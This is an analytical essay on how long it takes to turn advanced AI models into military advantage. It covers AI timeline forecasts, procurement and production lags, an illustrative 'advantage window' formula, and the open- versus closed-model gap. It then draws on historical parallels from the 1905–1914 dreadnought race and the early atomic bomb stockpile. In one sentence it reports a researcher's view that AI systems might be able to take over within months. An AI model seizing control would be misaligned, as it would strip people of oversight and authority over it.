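# How quickly advanced AI could become military advantage: months, years or decades

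## From an AI model to a fielded force

Many governments expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change how wars go, and the United States and China treat its development as a contest with each other. The contest starts with AI models, the large computer programs behind services such as ChatGPT. Companies train them on enormous quantities of text, code and images, and the best ones now write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little help. To use a model in war, armed forces have to build a system that uses it, check that the system works, pay for it, make enough of it and learn to fight with it.

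Published estimates of how long it takes to turn an AI model into a fielded force run from a few months to several decades, and much advice about AI strategy depends on which estimate its author assumes. A state that expects a breakthrough to win wars within months has reason to race for it or to stop a rival from achieving it. If the delay is more like twenty years, the same state would do better to focus on its factories, engineers and purchasing rules.

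### When AI arrives, and when it counts

People often confuse the question of when AI will match or surpass human experts with how long after that the military balance will shift. To keep these questions apart, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, separates three dates. The first is when a system with a given capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. The second is when people have built it into widely used products and routines. The third is when it begins to have a measurable effect on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

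A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on employment before 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. Both dates look very late now, and some of the 69-year gap comes from the wording of the questions, but the respondents clearly expected machines to be capable of the work before they were used for it everywhere.

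Answers to the first question have changed sharply in the past few weeks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the best human team in the world without any AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The 2027 date assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount.

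Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (with 1.3 to 3 times plausible), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Simple extrapolations then put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In the runs of the group's fuller model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027.

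These forecasters revise their views quickly and openly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their dates had barely moved, and even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. They wrote the November post in a hurry and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion. They have also overestimated the pace of progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

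Other forecasters moved in the same direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions to METR's estimate. The safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might be able to take over within six to twelve months, and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

None of this settles the second question. A superhuman AI researcher could work inside a company for months before any navy had a contract to use it. Sarma and colleagues warn, however, that a dangerous capability can have serious consequences long before it is widely used.

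### The steps from model to force

Suppose a navy wants to use a new model aboard small autonomous underwater drones to find mines on the seabed.

Engineers first have to turn the general model into a working application. They have to connect it to sonar recordings and make it small enough to run on the drone's own computer, because no data link to a distant server will work reliably under water. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, treats this as a general problem of military AI. Ships, aircraft and forward bases lose their connections, or an enemy jams them, and a model that works well in a Virginia data centre is then of no use. The national-security outlet The Cipher Brief reports that the US defence department's contract with OpenAI currently gives it access to the company's models only through the cloud, so it cannot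 build them into weapons, sensors or the equipment that troops carry.

The military must then test and approve the drone. It has to find out how often the drone misses a mine or reports a rock as one, and whether an enemy can fool it with decoys. It also has to decide who is accountable if a ship sinks in water the drone had marked as clear. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is "the gap between prototype and trusted operational use". He said battlefield AI needs clean data, secure places to run, clear authorities, records that an auditor can follow and an accountable human. It also has to work with older systems that weren't designed for this pace of change.

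After a successful trial, a military still has to secure the money for a fleet. A research budget can pay for a dozen experimental drones, but buying thousands requires a programme with approved requirements and its own line in the defence budget. Officials have to specify what the drone must do, estimate its lifetime cost, and argue for it against ships and aircraft that already have supporters. A legislature then votes on the money. Budgets are usually annual, so a project that misses one round may wait a year for the next.

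Money in hand, the contractor still needs a supply chain: batteries, pressure hulls, sonar parts and chips, from firms that can deliver in the thousands and preferably not from firms in the rival's country. Production follows, with new assembly lines, new workers and a good many early units that fail inspection. Numbers matter a great deal here, because ten drones may clear a harbour entrance and be no help at all in a wide strait. (How fast AI and robots could make factories multiply their output is a dispute of its own.)

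The last step is training and doctrine (a force's agreed way of fighting). Crews must learn to launch and repair the drones, commanders must decide whether to trust a drone's report enough to send ships through, and planners must work out what a fleet can attempt now that mines delay it less. This takes people who understand both the technology and the job, and armed forces struggle to keep them. Dotterrer, one of the first officers in a US Army scheme to train such specialists, reports that its members do worse at promotion than the army at large.

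In practice the steps overlap. A ministry can order parts before testing ends, and units can practise with prototypes. Some systems also skip steps. A program that only sorts intelligence reports, for example, needs hardly any supply chain or production, which is one reason to expect military software to arrive sooner than military machines.

### Where AI might save time

AI already helps most with the first step, building an application, because that work is largely writing and checking code. It could also help a fair amount with testing, by simulating thousands of searches or inventing decoys that human testers would miss, although the drone would still need trials at sea. A model can draft budget documents quickly, but legislators have to vote on the budget. In the supply chain, AI could find substitute parts or redesign the drone around what suppliers have in stock, but a new battery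 plant would take time to build. Simulators and easier-to-use software would shorten training, though commanders would still want to see the drone work before risking a ship on it.

Suppose, for illustration, that going from an AI model to a fielded force takes 60 months, with 12 of them spent on software and test design. If AI does that part ten times faster, the total falls only to about 49 months. Getting it under a year would also require shortening the other 48 months of work.

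Much of the disagreement is about whether AI could speed up its own adoption. Sarma and colleagues set out the case that it could. A sufficiently capable system might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay its adoption, while commercial and military rivalry pushes everyone to let it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so software at least can spread very fast. The counterargument is that sign-ups are a poor guide to deep use, and that regulation, liability, reorganisation, physical infrastructure and public opposition slow adoption however capable the technology is. Sarma and colleagues think today's productivity data cannot settle the question, because slow integration looks much like the early stage of fast integration. They suspect the answer will come only when far more capable systems meet real obstacles.

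### The advantage window

Four quantities make the argument easier to follow.

- The *AI lead* (L) is the time between one side having a given AI capability and its rival having the same capability.
- The *conversion lag* is the time from having the capability to fielding forces that use it in useful numbers. The leader's lag is C1 and the rival's is C2.
- The *response lag* (R) is the time a rival needs, once the leader has fielded the capability, to blunt it by other means, such as decoys, jamming or a change of tactics.
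- The *advantage window* (W) is the period in which the leader has a usable capability that the rival can neither match nor blunt.

A simple formula connects them. It is only an illustration and comes from no published model. Start the clock on the day the leader gets the capability. The leader fields its new force in month C1. The rival gets the capability in month L and fields its own force in month L + C2. The leader therefore has the field to itself for L + C2 − C1 months, unless the rival finds a countermeasure first:

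**W = the smaller of (L + C2 − C1) and R**

If L + C2 − C1 comes out negative, the leader in AI has no window at all, because the rival has fielded first. Here are three cases with the same six-month AI lead, in months:

| L | C1 | C2 | Leader fields in month | Rival fields in month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 66 | A window of at most 6 months, at the end of year five |
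| 6 | 60 | 36 | 60 | 42 | The rival fields first, by 18 months |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | A window of at most 6 months, almost at once |

The first and third cases have windows of the same length. When both sides convert at the same speed, C1 and C2 cancel out, and the window equals the AI lead or the response lag, R, whichever is shorter. Slow conversion therefore delays the window and makes it far less certain, but does not in itself shorten it. Over five years, a rival can watch budgets, trials and exercises and prepare its countermeasure, so that R is close to zero when the new force appears. Even an R of two months would limit the window to two months, however long the AI lead was.

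Slow conversion also makes the leader more vulnerable to a rival whose only advantage is better organisation. In the second case, the rival starts half a year late but finishes a year and a half ahead through faster procurement and production. If the leader needed only a month to convert, even a rival that converted instantly would finish five months behind.

The formula treats the lags as fixed, but they may change. Suppose that in month 24 the leader gets better AI that halves all its remaining work, and that the rival gets the same tool six months later. The leader then fields in month 42 and the rival in month 48. The window opens 18 months sooner but still lasts six months. To lengthen it, the leader would need tools that the rival does not get, or gets after longer and longer delays. Some people expect this to happen once AI does most AI research.

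### How large the AI lead is

The best public evidence comes from comparing closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, with open-weight models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained weights, the numerical parameters a model acquires in training, that anyone may download and run. The strongest closed models are American and the strongest open-weight ones are Chinese, so the gap between them is a rough measure of the American lead. Any state with the computers to run the best open-weight models need be no further behind than that gap.

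*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on a common index and counts back to the first publicly available closed model that had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Several earlier flagship releases started out two to six months behind.

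Other measures give somewhat longer gaps between open and closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months, based on how long a task AI models can complete. On that estimate, closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones can. Mozilla also cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a wider gap of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills.

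These figures leave out models that companies and governments keep private. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China, too, runs models that outsiders never see, so the true gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

A three-month lead in AI could easily be lost while turning a model into a fielded force. If the leader takes 60 months to do this, a rival three months behind can catch up by doing it in 57, which is only 5% less time. No defence ministry can forecast its own programmes that precisely. But if METR is right that Anthropic is moving at twice its historical rate, a three-month lead today represents about as much progress as a six-month lead did at the old pace.

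### Why rivals catch up quickly

Research on AI is unusually public. Dotterrer counts nearly 45,000 AI papers posted in 2025 on the main open server for scientific manuscripts, up from about 12,500 in 2021. Dotterrer also notes that leading companies have published detailed technical reports as well as general principles. Researchers also move between countries, although less than they used to. Dotterrer estimates that an adversary can reproduce a breakthrough in months or even weeks.

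Releasing a model's weights goes further, because it gives others the finished model. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, volunteers produced improved variants within weeks. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, despite tight limits on computing power, used techniques from Western research to build R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. Other Chinese laboratories built on R1 within months.

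Rivals can copy some of even a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This costs much less than learning the same patterns from raw data. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites a 2023 demonstration in which Stanford researchers spent $600 to reproduce a model's ability to follow instructions. Elbaum blames distillation for much of the narrowing of the gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% in 2026 on one public leaderboard. Rivals could also steal a model. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights.

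Dotterrer argues that when everyone has the same ideas, the advantage goes to whoever has the computing power, skilled people and organisation to field something first. The Pentagon seems to agree, and has directed its staff to integrate commercial models within thirty days of their public release. That target is demanding, but it applies only to the model and doesn't change the mine-hunting drone's budget or battery supplier.

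The lead could grow again. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaison officers inside AI companies and secure a period of exclusive access before each public release, which would add to L. Companies could also publish less, or keep their best systems for internal research so that rivals could not query and distil them. These measures would add a larger advantage if progress were fast. They would also reduce the companies' sales, and a firm seems unlikely to accept a long delay while competitors release freely.

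### Months, years or decades

A temporary lead could be worth very little, or it could amount to a *decisive strategic advantage*, one large enough for a single actor to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect the first state or company with sufficiently advanced AI to gain such an advantage. They argue that once AI does most AI research, progress compounds and any gap between the leader and the rest can only widen. The leader then uses its AI to develop drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, and defences that stop the rival's missiles. The paper contrasts this with a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents think AI will take over much human work without giving any one actor a military technology that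 lets it prevail over everyone else.

In the formula's terms, the dominance doctrine depends on L growing, C1 being short and R being longer than the time it takes to win. Most people who write about timescales tend to have one of three overall delays in mind instead.

The shortest estimate is months, on the view that AI able to do research and engineering by itself will work through the steps above on its own. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that even a lead of months could therefore be decisive. The middle estimate is years. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armed forces take years to absorb AI. The longest estimate is decades. It rests partly on the precedent of electricity, which American factories adopted two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. It also draws on the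 political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that great powers have risen by spreading a new technology through their whole economies, whether or not they invented it.

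## The dreadnought race, 1905–1914

Before the First World War, Britain and Germany competed to build battleships, the most heavily armed warships of their day. Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906. It was so much more powerful than earlier battleships that people came to call all later ships of its kind "dreadnoughts" and earlier ones "pre-dreadnoughts". Germany commissioned its first equivalent less than three years later. Both navies kept exact dates, so we can calculate in months how long Britain took to turn a new design into a ship and how long Germany took to catch up.

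A typical battleship of 1900 had four heavy guns and many lighter ones. *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns, and steam turbines that drove it at 21 knots. Navies expected to fight at longer and longer ranges, where light guns were less useful and their shell splashes made it hard for gunners to see where the heavy shells had landed.

Britain had hardly any lead in ideas, and was the first to complete an all-big-gun battleship because of its capacity to build. The Italian naval architect Vittorio Cuniberti had published a proposal for one in 1903. Japan started building *Satsuma* five months before Britain started *Dreadnought*, but a shortage left it with only four of its planned twelve 12-inch guns. The United States began design work in 1904 but did not order a ship until 1906.

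### Fourteen months at Portsmouth

| | HMS *Dreadnought* | SMS *Nassau* |
|---|---|---|
| Keel laid (assembly begins) | 2 October 1905 | 22 July 1907 |
| Launched | 10 February 1906 | 7 March 1908 |
| Commissioned (enters service) | 11 December 1906 | 1 October 1909 |
| Keel to commissioning | 14 months | 26 months |

The fourteen-month figure leaves out a good deal of preparation. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, gave Parliament a fuller account on 29 March 1909, recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1909). The Admiralty, which ran the navy, had placed its first order for materials on 11 July 1905, 17 months before the ship entered service. It had ordered the gun mountings, the machinery that carries and turns the guns, about six months before that, so *Dreadnought* took about 23 months from the order for its mountings to entering service.

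Portsmouth dockyard built HMS *Dreadnought* very fast. The yard had a reputation as the quickest in the world, and it stockpiled material and prepared parts before laying the keel. The designers simplified the hull and used a small range of standard steel plates. The workforce grew to 3,000 men, who worked 69 hours a week instead of the usual 48. McKenna said the navy had wanted to test the first ship of the class as soon as possible, and that it built later ones under normal conditions, with as little overtime as possible. HMS *Neptune*, a later dreadnought from the same dockyard, took almost exactly 24 months from keel laying to commissioning.

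Many accounts add that the navy gave *Dreadnought* turrets already on order for two battleships of the older type, *Lord Nelson* and *Agamemnon*. McKenna's dates fit this story, since they put the order for the mountings at around January 1905, when the committee designing *Dreadnought* had only just begun to meet. Some naval historians reply that *Dreadnought* had its own turrets, which were moved to the front of the queue. Either way, Britain's gun industry was already making mountings of this kind, and *Lord Nelson* had to wait. It entered service almost two years after *Dreadnought*, although its keel was laid five months earlier.

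The navy also had trained sailors for its new ships, mostly because it could move them from old ones. McKenna told Parliament that twelve more dreadnoughts by 1912 would mean keeping twelve fewer of the larger existing ships in commission, unless the country paid for far more men and dockyards.

### The German reply

*Nassau* entered service almost 34 months after *Dreadnought*. Germany laid its keel about 22 months after Britain laid *Dreadnought*'s, and took 12 months longer to build the ship. In the window formula, these two delays add up to the 34 months. Three sister ships followed by the end of May 1910.

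Britain could do little with most of this window because it had only one dreadnought battleship. The Admiralty had waited to test it before ordering more, and the next, *Bellerophon*, did not enter service until February 1909. When *Nassau* entered service that October, Britain had four such battleships and three battlecruisers, which were faster, more lightly armoured ships with the same heavy guns. After that, Britain stayed ahead by building more of these ships than Germany did.

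A rival that already has the industry can therefore copy a visible weapon in roughly the time it takes to build one, plus some months to change its plans. Concealment gained Britain very little. The dockyard at Portsmouth screened the building slip and tried to suggest that the Dreadnought was nothing unusual, but anyone could see what the ship was once it went to sea, and other navies had already thought of the design.

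Germany first had to rebuild part of its industry. Many German slips, the sloping platforms on which yards build ships, were too small for a dreadnought. McKenna believed that Germany had at most one or two large enough in early 1907. He said that by March 1909 it had 14, with three more under construction.

### What happened to Britain's older fleet

In 1905 Britain had far more battleships than any other country, and *Dreadnought* made all of them less valuable. In a speech on 16 March 1909, McKenna compared a battleship to a machine in a factory (Hansard, *House of Commons*, 1909). An old machine still works after a better one comes on the market, but its owner will want to scrap it sooner. He said the older ships were not yet obsolete, but "their life has been shortened", and one day Britain's superiority would depend on dreadnoughts alone.

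The Admiralty expected to have 40 efficient pre-dreadnoughts in 1912, and Germany had about 20 in 1914. Britain's lead in dreadnoughts was narrower, with 16 ships to Germany's 13 in the British government's figures for 1911. Among the pre-dreadnoughts, *Lord Nelson* lost its value fastest. It was out of date on the day it was commissioned, although it had cost about £1.65 million, at most 8% less than *Dreadnought*.

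Britain had also given up its practice of letting rivals innovate first. Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, reminded the Commons of a "most happy period" when the navy could wait for a foreign rival to start a new ship, start a slightly better one, and finish at the same time. A country that builds faster than its rivals has little reason to innovate, because it can let them take the risk and then outbuild them.

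Britain still had reason to build *Dreadnought*. Japan and the United States were already working on similar ships, so Britain's old fleet was going to lose value whatever the Admiralty did, and moving first at least gave Britain an early lead in the new type. But every country was starting from close to zero, so one that could never have caught up in old battleships now had a chance in new ones. Newer designs outclassed *Dreadnought* itself within five years, and the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, warned in the same debate against building too many ships of one type when a better one might soon appear.

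### The naval scare of 1909

German law set how many large warships the country would start each year. In the autumn of 1908 the British Admiralty learned that Germany had already assigned two ships of the 1909–10 programme to shipyards in Danzig and Hamburg, although the government was not supposed to order them until April 1909. If Germany started building early, it might finish the ships ahead of schedule.

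*Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, by the naval historian Seligmann, traces where Britain got its information about German shipbuilding. Britain had no secret service until the end of 1909, and the navy's budget for secret work was £500 a year. Britain relied mainly on its attaché in Berlin, Captain Herbert Heath, who confirmed a newspaper report about the early orders. It also used Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer and a senior manager at the arms company Vickers. In February 1909 the Danzig yard refused to let Dawson in, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw workers already assembling a large battleship. He also reported that Krupp, Germany's main maker of guns and armour, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, which both products required, for the second half of the year. That was about as much as all the main British arms firms used annually.

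These reports alarmed the Admiralty because it already believed that Germany's capacity to build battleships was growing. Guns and mountings took longer to make than a hull, so Krupp's workshops seemed to set the limit on German shipbuilding, and Krupp was expanding quickly. An earlier attaché had seen it building two new workshops in 1907, each with 22,000 square metres of floor space. In July 1908 the director of naval intelligence, Captain Edmond Slade, concluded that Germany would soon be able to start eight or nine battleships a year and finish them in two and a half to three years. An Admiralty study had just put Britain's maximum at six a year, each taking two years.

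McKenna told the Commons that Germany could now produce the guns, armour and mountings for eight battleships in a year, which any expert would have thought ridiculous two years earlier. The politicians then argued about how many ships this would mean, counting battleships and battlecruisers together.

| Forecast | German ships | British ships | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, "certain", during 1911 | 13 | 16 | Germany completes the ships it has already begun or prepared |
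| Government, possible, by April 1912 | 17 | 20, if Parliament allows four extra | Germany speeds up its next four as well |
| Balfour, by April 1912 | 21 | 20 | Germany starts eight ships in 1909, as Balfour believed it had in 1908 |
| Balfour's worst case, by April 1912 | 25 | 20 | Germany starts a further four in April 1910 |
| Actual number, spring 1912 | 10 | | |

Balfour also assumed in his figures that both countries could build a dreadnought in two years, although he admitted that recent British ships had taken 27 to 29 months.

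### Why the forecasts were wrong

The Admiralty was right that Germany had promised contracts early. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German building programme, admitted this at the end of March 1909. He said the purpose was to get a better price, and that he still expected delivery 36 months after the official contract date of 1 April. He added that one of the yards had started work early to avoid laying off workers.

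British officials misjudged what happened next. Seligmann found that German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to complete a large warship. (*Nassau*'s 26 months run only from the laying of the keel.) The German navy caused delays by repeatedly changing designs and inspecting late, but armour was a worse problem. Krupp and one partner firm made almost all of it, and because the navy could not buy elsewhere, it could not make them deliver on time. The British had studied Krupp's gun shops closely and correctly judged them excellent, but their surviving papers contain little evidence that they knew ships were waiting for armour plate.

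Estimates of how many ships Germany could have ready by April 1912 depended heavily on building time. Germany had nine dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in its programmes up to 1908–9, and four more in 1909–10. If a ship took 24 months to build, any begun by April 1910 would be ready by April 1912, which is how Balfour reached his figures of 21 and 25. At 36 months, only ships begun by April 1909 would be ready, so Germany could have at most 13. At 40 months, the total would be about nine. Although British observers could count ships, slips and cranes, they could not see how long German yards would wait for armour.

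In February 1911, McKenna told Parliament about a second misreading (Hansard, 1911). Germany had asked for much larger first payments on its new ships, and the Admiralty had taken this as another sign of faster work. McKenna said the payments were larger simply because the ships cost more.

Politicians and historians have long disputed whether the Admiralty believed its own warnings. David Lloyd George, then chancellor of the exchequer, dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip". Some historians have suggested that the navy used the German threat to win a bigger budget. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, a web article, blames H. H. Mulliner, the head of an arms firm short of work, who had been warning the government about Krupp since 1906. Seligmann's evidence is against these claims. The Admiralty distrusted Mulliner because he stood to gain, and its attachés had reported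 Krupp's expansion independently. McKenna had taken office as a known opponent of naval spending and risked his career by changing sides. Admirals also wrote of the danger in private letters, where they had no public to alarm. The case that the Admiralty acted in good faith is persuasive, but it was less careful about interested parties than this suggests, since Dawson's employer, like Mulliner's, stood to gain from new orders.

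### What Parliament bought

The government's estimates for 1909–10 included four large ships, twice as many as the year before. The government also asked for power to order materials for four more if Germany built faster. Asquith said it wanted this power only because Germany might have 17 ships. The opposition and much of the press wanted all eight at once, under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait".

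On 29 March, thirteen days after his first speech, McKenna told the Commons that Germany now said it would not have 13 ships until the end of 1912, which cast doubt on the forecast. Hansard shows that on 26 July he announced that Britain would build the second four ships anyway and complete them by March 1912. His reasons were now that Italy and Austria had each decided to build four dreadnoughts, and that over the previous three years Britain had started eight large ships and Germany eleven.

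In February 1911 Robert Harcourt, a member of the governing party, asked why Britain was completing 20 ships rather than 16, given that the government had dropped the forecast of 17. McKenna replied that the question was too complicated for a short answer and promised to deal with it in the next debate on the naval budget (Hansard, 1911).

So the mistake explains only some of the eight ships. Four were in the budget from the start, partly because of the reports from Germany, and the Italian and Austrian programmes were real. But without the mistaken forecast the government would not have asked for the other four in March, and once it had, dropping them would have been politically very difficult. At *Dreadnought*'s price, four ships cost about £7 million, a fifth of the naval budget for 1909–10. A false belief about a rival's factories can add to an arms race even when everyone involved is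 sincere and most of the reports are true.

Its effect on Germany is harder to establish. The German government had told Asquith that its programme would stay the same whether Britain built a hundred dreadnoughts or none. The British continued to overestimate German output. According to Hansard, McKenna later forecast that Germany would have 21 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers by March 1914 if it kept to its programme. Germany did not reach that number until after the war had begun.

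## The atomic bomb, 1939–1955

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own just over 49 months later, on 29 August 1949. This lead was longer than the 34 months between *Dreadnought* and *Nassau*, and one atomic bomb could destroy a city, but the United States did not come to dominate the Soviet Union in those four years. For most of that time, it had very little ability to fight an atomic war.

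### Six and a half years to a bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium in December 1938. Each nucleus that splits also releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei, and within weeks several physicists saw that a chain reaction was possible. In October 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt received a letter from Albert Einstein, who believed that Germany was supporting research in this area. A Department of Energy history describes Roosevelt as noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, but he changed his mind over breakfast the next morning.

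This got the scientists a committee but little else. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts about half a year without serious government involvement, then three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. The American government spent $15 million during the minor phase and $1.8 billion during the major one. In 1941 British scientists sent a report on how to build a bomb, but the head of the American committee filed it without showing it to the scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why nobody had replied.

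In September 1942 General Leslie Groves took over what became the Manhattan Project, with the highest priority for materials. The first test came less than three years later.

### Where the money and time went

Most of the work was making the explosive material. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is chemically identical and slightly heavier, so separating the two takes an enormous amount of machinery. The alternative is plutonium. A nuclear reactor turns some uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can then extract. The Americans tried both at once, with uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State.

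*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the $1.89 billion the project had cost by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge took 63%, Hanford 21%, and Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, 4%. Nearly three quarters of the total went on plant construction and other one-off costs, and the rest on operations. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives an average of $5 billion per bomb in 1996 prices, but that figure spreads the cost of the factories over the first few bombs, and later ones were much cheaper.

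Uranium production also set the date of the first uranium bomb. Los Alamos finished designing it in February 1945, then waited until late July for enough uranium-235. The plutonium bomb was harder to design. It worked by implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once, and its design and its plutonium were ready at about the same time. All scientific work made up about 8% of the budget, but Ord warns that spending understates the difficulty of such work, because scientists cost little to employ and were in very short supply. Building a bomb still took more than good physics. Wellerstein argues that German scientists were not very far behind in their understanding, but Germany never started an industrial programme.

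### The stockpile

The American government has since published the size of its early stockpile. The Soviet figures are later estimates by outside researchers.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |
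| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |

Even the early American figures overstate the number of usable bombs, because they count sets of parts. One historian estimated that the stock in April 1947 was enough for perhaps seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) describes President Harry Truman learning the true state of the stockpile that year. Someone present recalled that he "looked grim and gray". Military planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union.

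Production had slowed partly because workers and scientists went home after the war and technical trouble threatened to close at least part of Hanford. The handover from Groves's organisation to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in January 1947 was also chaotic. Officials also hesitated to build more Nagasaki-type bombs, which they knew to be inefficient, when better ones were on the way. Asquith had given the same reason in 1909 for not ordering too many dreadnoughts.

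The air force at first had few aircraft that could carry the bomb. The standard American heavy bomber, the B-29, needed a modified bomb bay and extra electronics. The one atomic bomber unit had 15 such aircraft in August 1945. Strategic Air Command, which the United States set up in 1946 to run its long-range bombers, had 23 in the spring of 1947 and about 35 in the middle of 1948. The total passed 120 in January 1949 and reached about 250 by mid-1950. By the end of 1955 the command had more than 1,000 bombers, most of them jets.

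Trained teams also had to assemble the bombs. A team of 39 people needed two days to prepare one bomb of the early type, and training a team took six months. The armed forces had no assembly team in 1947 and only one in March 1948, as the crisis over Berlin began. That team was in the Pacific preparing for a series of tests. Planners doubted that the armed forces could assemble 20 bombs in a month. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website, the military had six teams in January 1949 and a seventh in training.

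Secrecy slowed all this down further. Mechanics waited up to six months for permission to work on the modified B-29s, and in March 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission had a backlog of more than 3,200 security clearances. The makers of a new bomber, the B-45, delivered it with a bomb bay too small for the atomic bomb, because nobody had been allowed to tell them how big the bomb was. When General Curtis LeMay, then in charge of air force research, asked Groves how many bombs there were, Groves replied that he forced himself to forget the numbers.

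### Why the monopoly did not bring dominance

In the window formula, the United States had a lead (L) of 49 months, and conversion (C1) took nearly all of it. The US war plan is probably the best measure of how many bombs were needed to be useful. In early 1949 the plan called for 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, and the United States reached that number only during that year. The Soviet Union took until about 1954 to build a similar number. By that measure, the advantage window could have lasted about five years, but it opened around the time the US monopoly ended.

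American bombers would have had trouble reaching the Soviet Union. Weapons and Warfare's *B-29 and B-36* explains that the B-29 and its successor, the B-50, were too slow to escape jet fighters and could not reach their targets from the continental United States. They would have had to start from Britain, the Middle East or Okinawa, and the host governments might have objected. The larger B-36, which could fly from America, entered service only in 1948.

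Most of Strategic Air Command was in poor shape too. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, few of its 16 bomber groups were fully manned or operational at the end of 1947, and the air force could not afford to modernise the command until 1950. In a test at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, a hand-picked crew that had practised for months missed a stationary battleship by nearly half a mile in perfect weather. In January 1949 LeMay, by then in charge of the command, ordered a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, and not one crew carried it out as instructed.

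The bombs were also small compared with what they had to do. The one that destroyed Nagasaki had the force of about 21,000 tons of TNT, enough to wreck the centre of a large city. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that, if every bomb reached its target, the attack on 70 cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. Even then, the committee concluded, the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, nor would it seriously weaken the Soviet army's ability to advance into Western Europe.

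American planners consistently expected a Soviet advance into Western Europe. A 1946 plan counted 197 Soviet and satellite divisions against 17 on the Western side, and assumed that most of the continent would fall. An American attack might ruin Soviet cities without preventing the loss of Paris, so the Soviet Union had a partial answer to the bomb before the United States had built many. This makes the response lag (R) very short.

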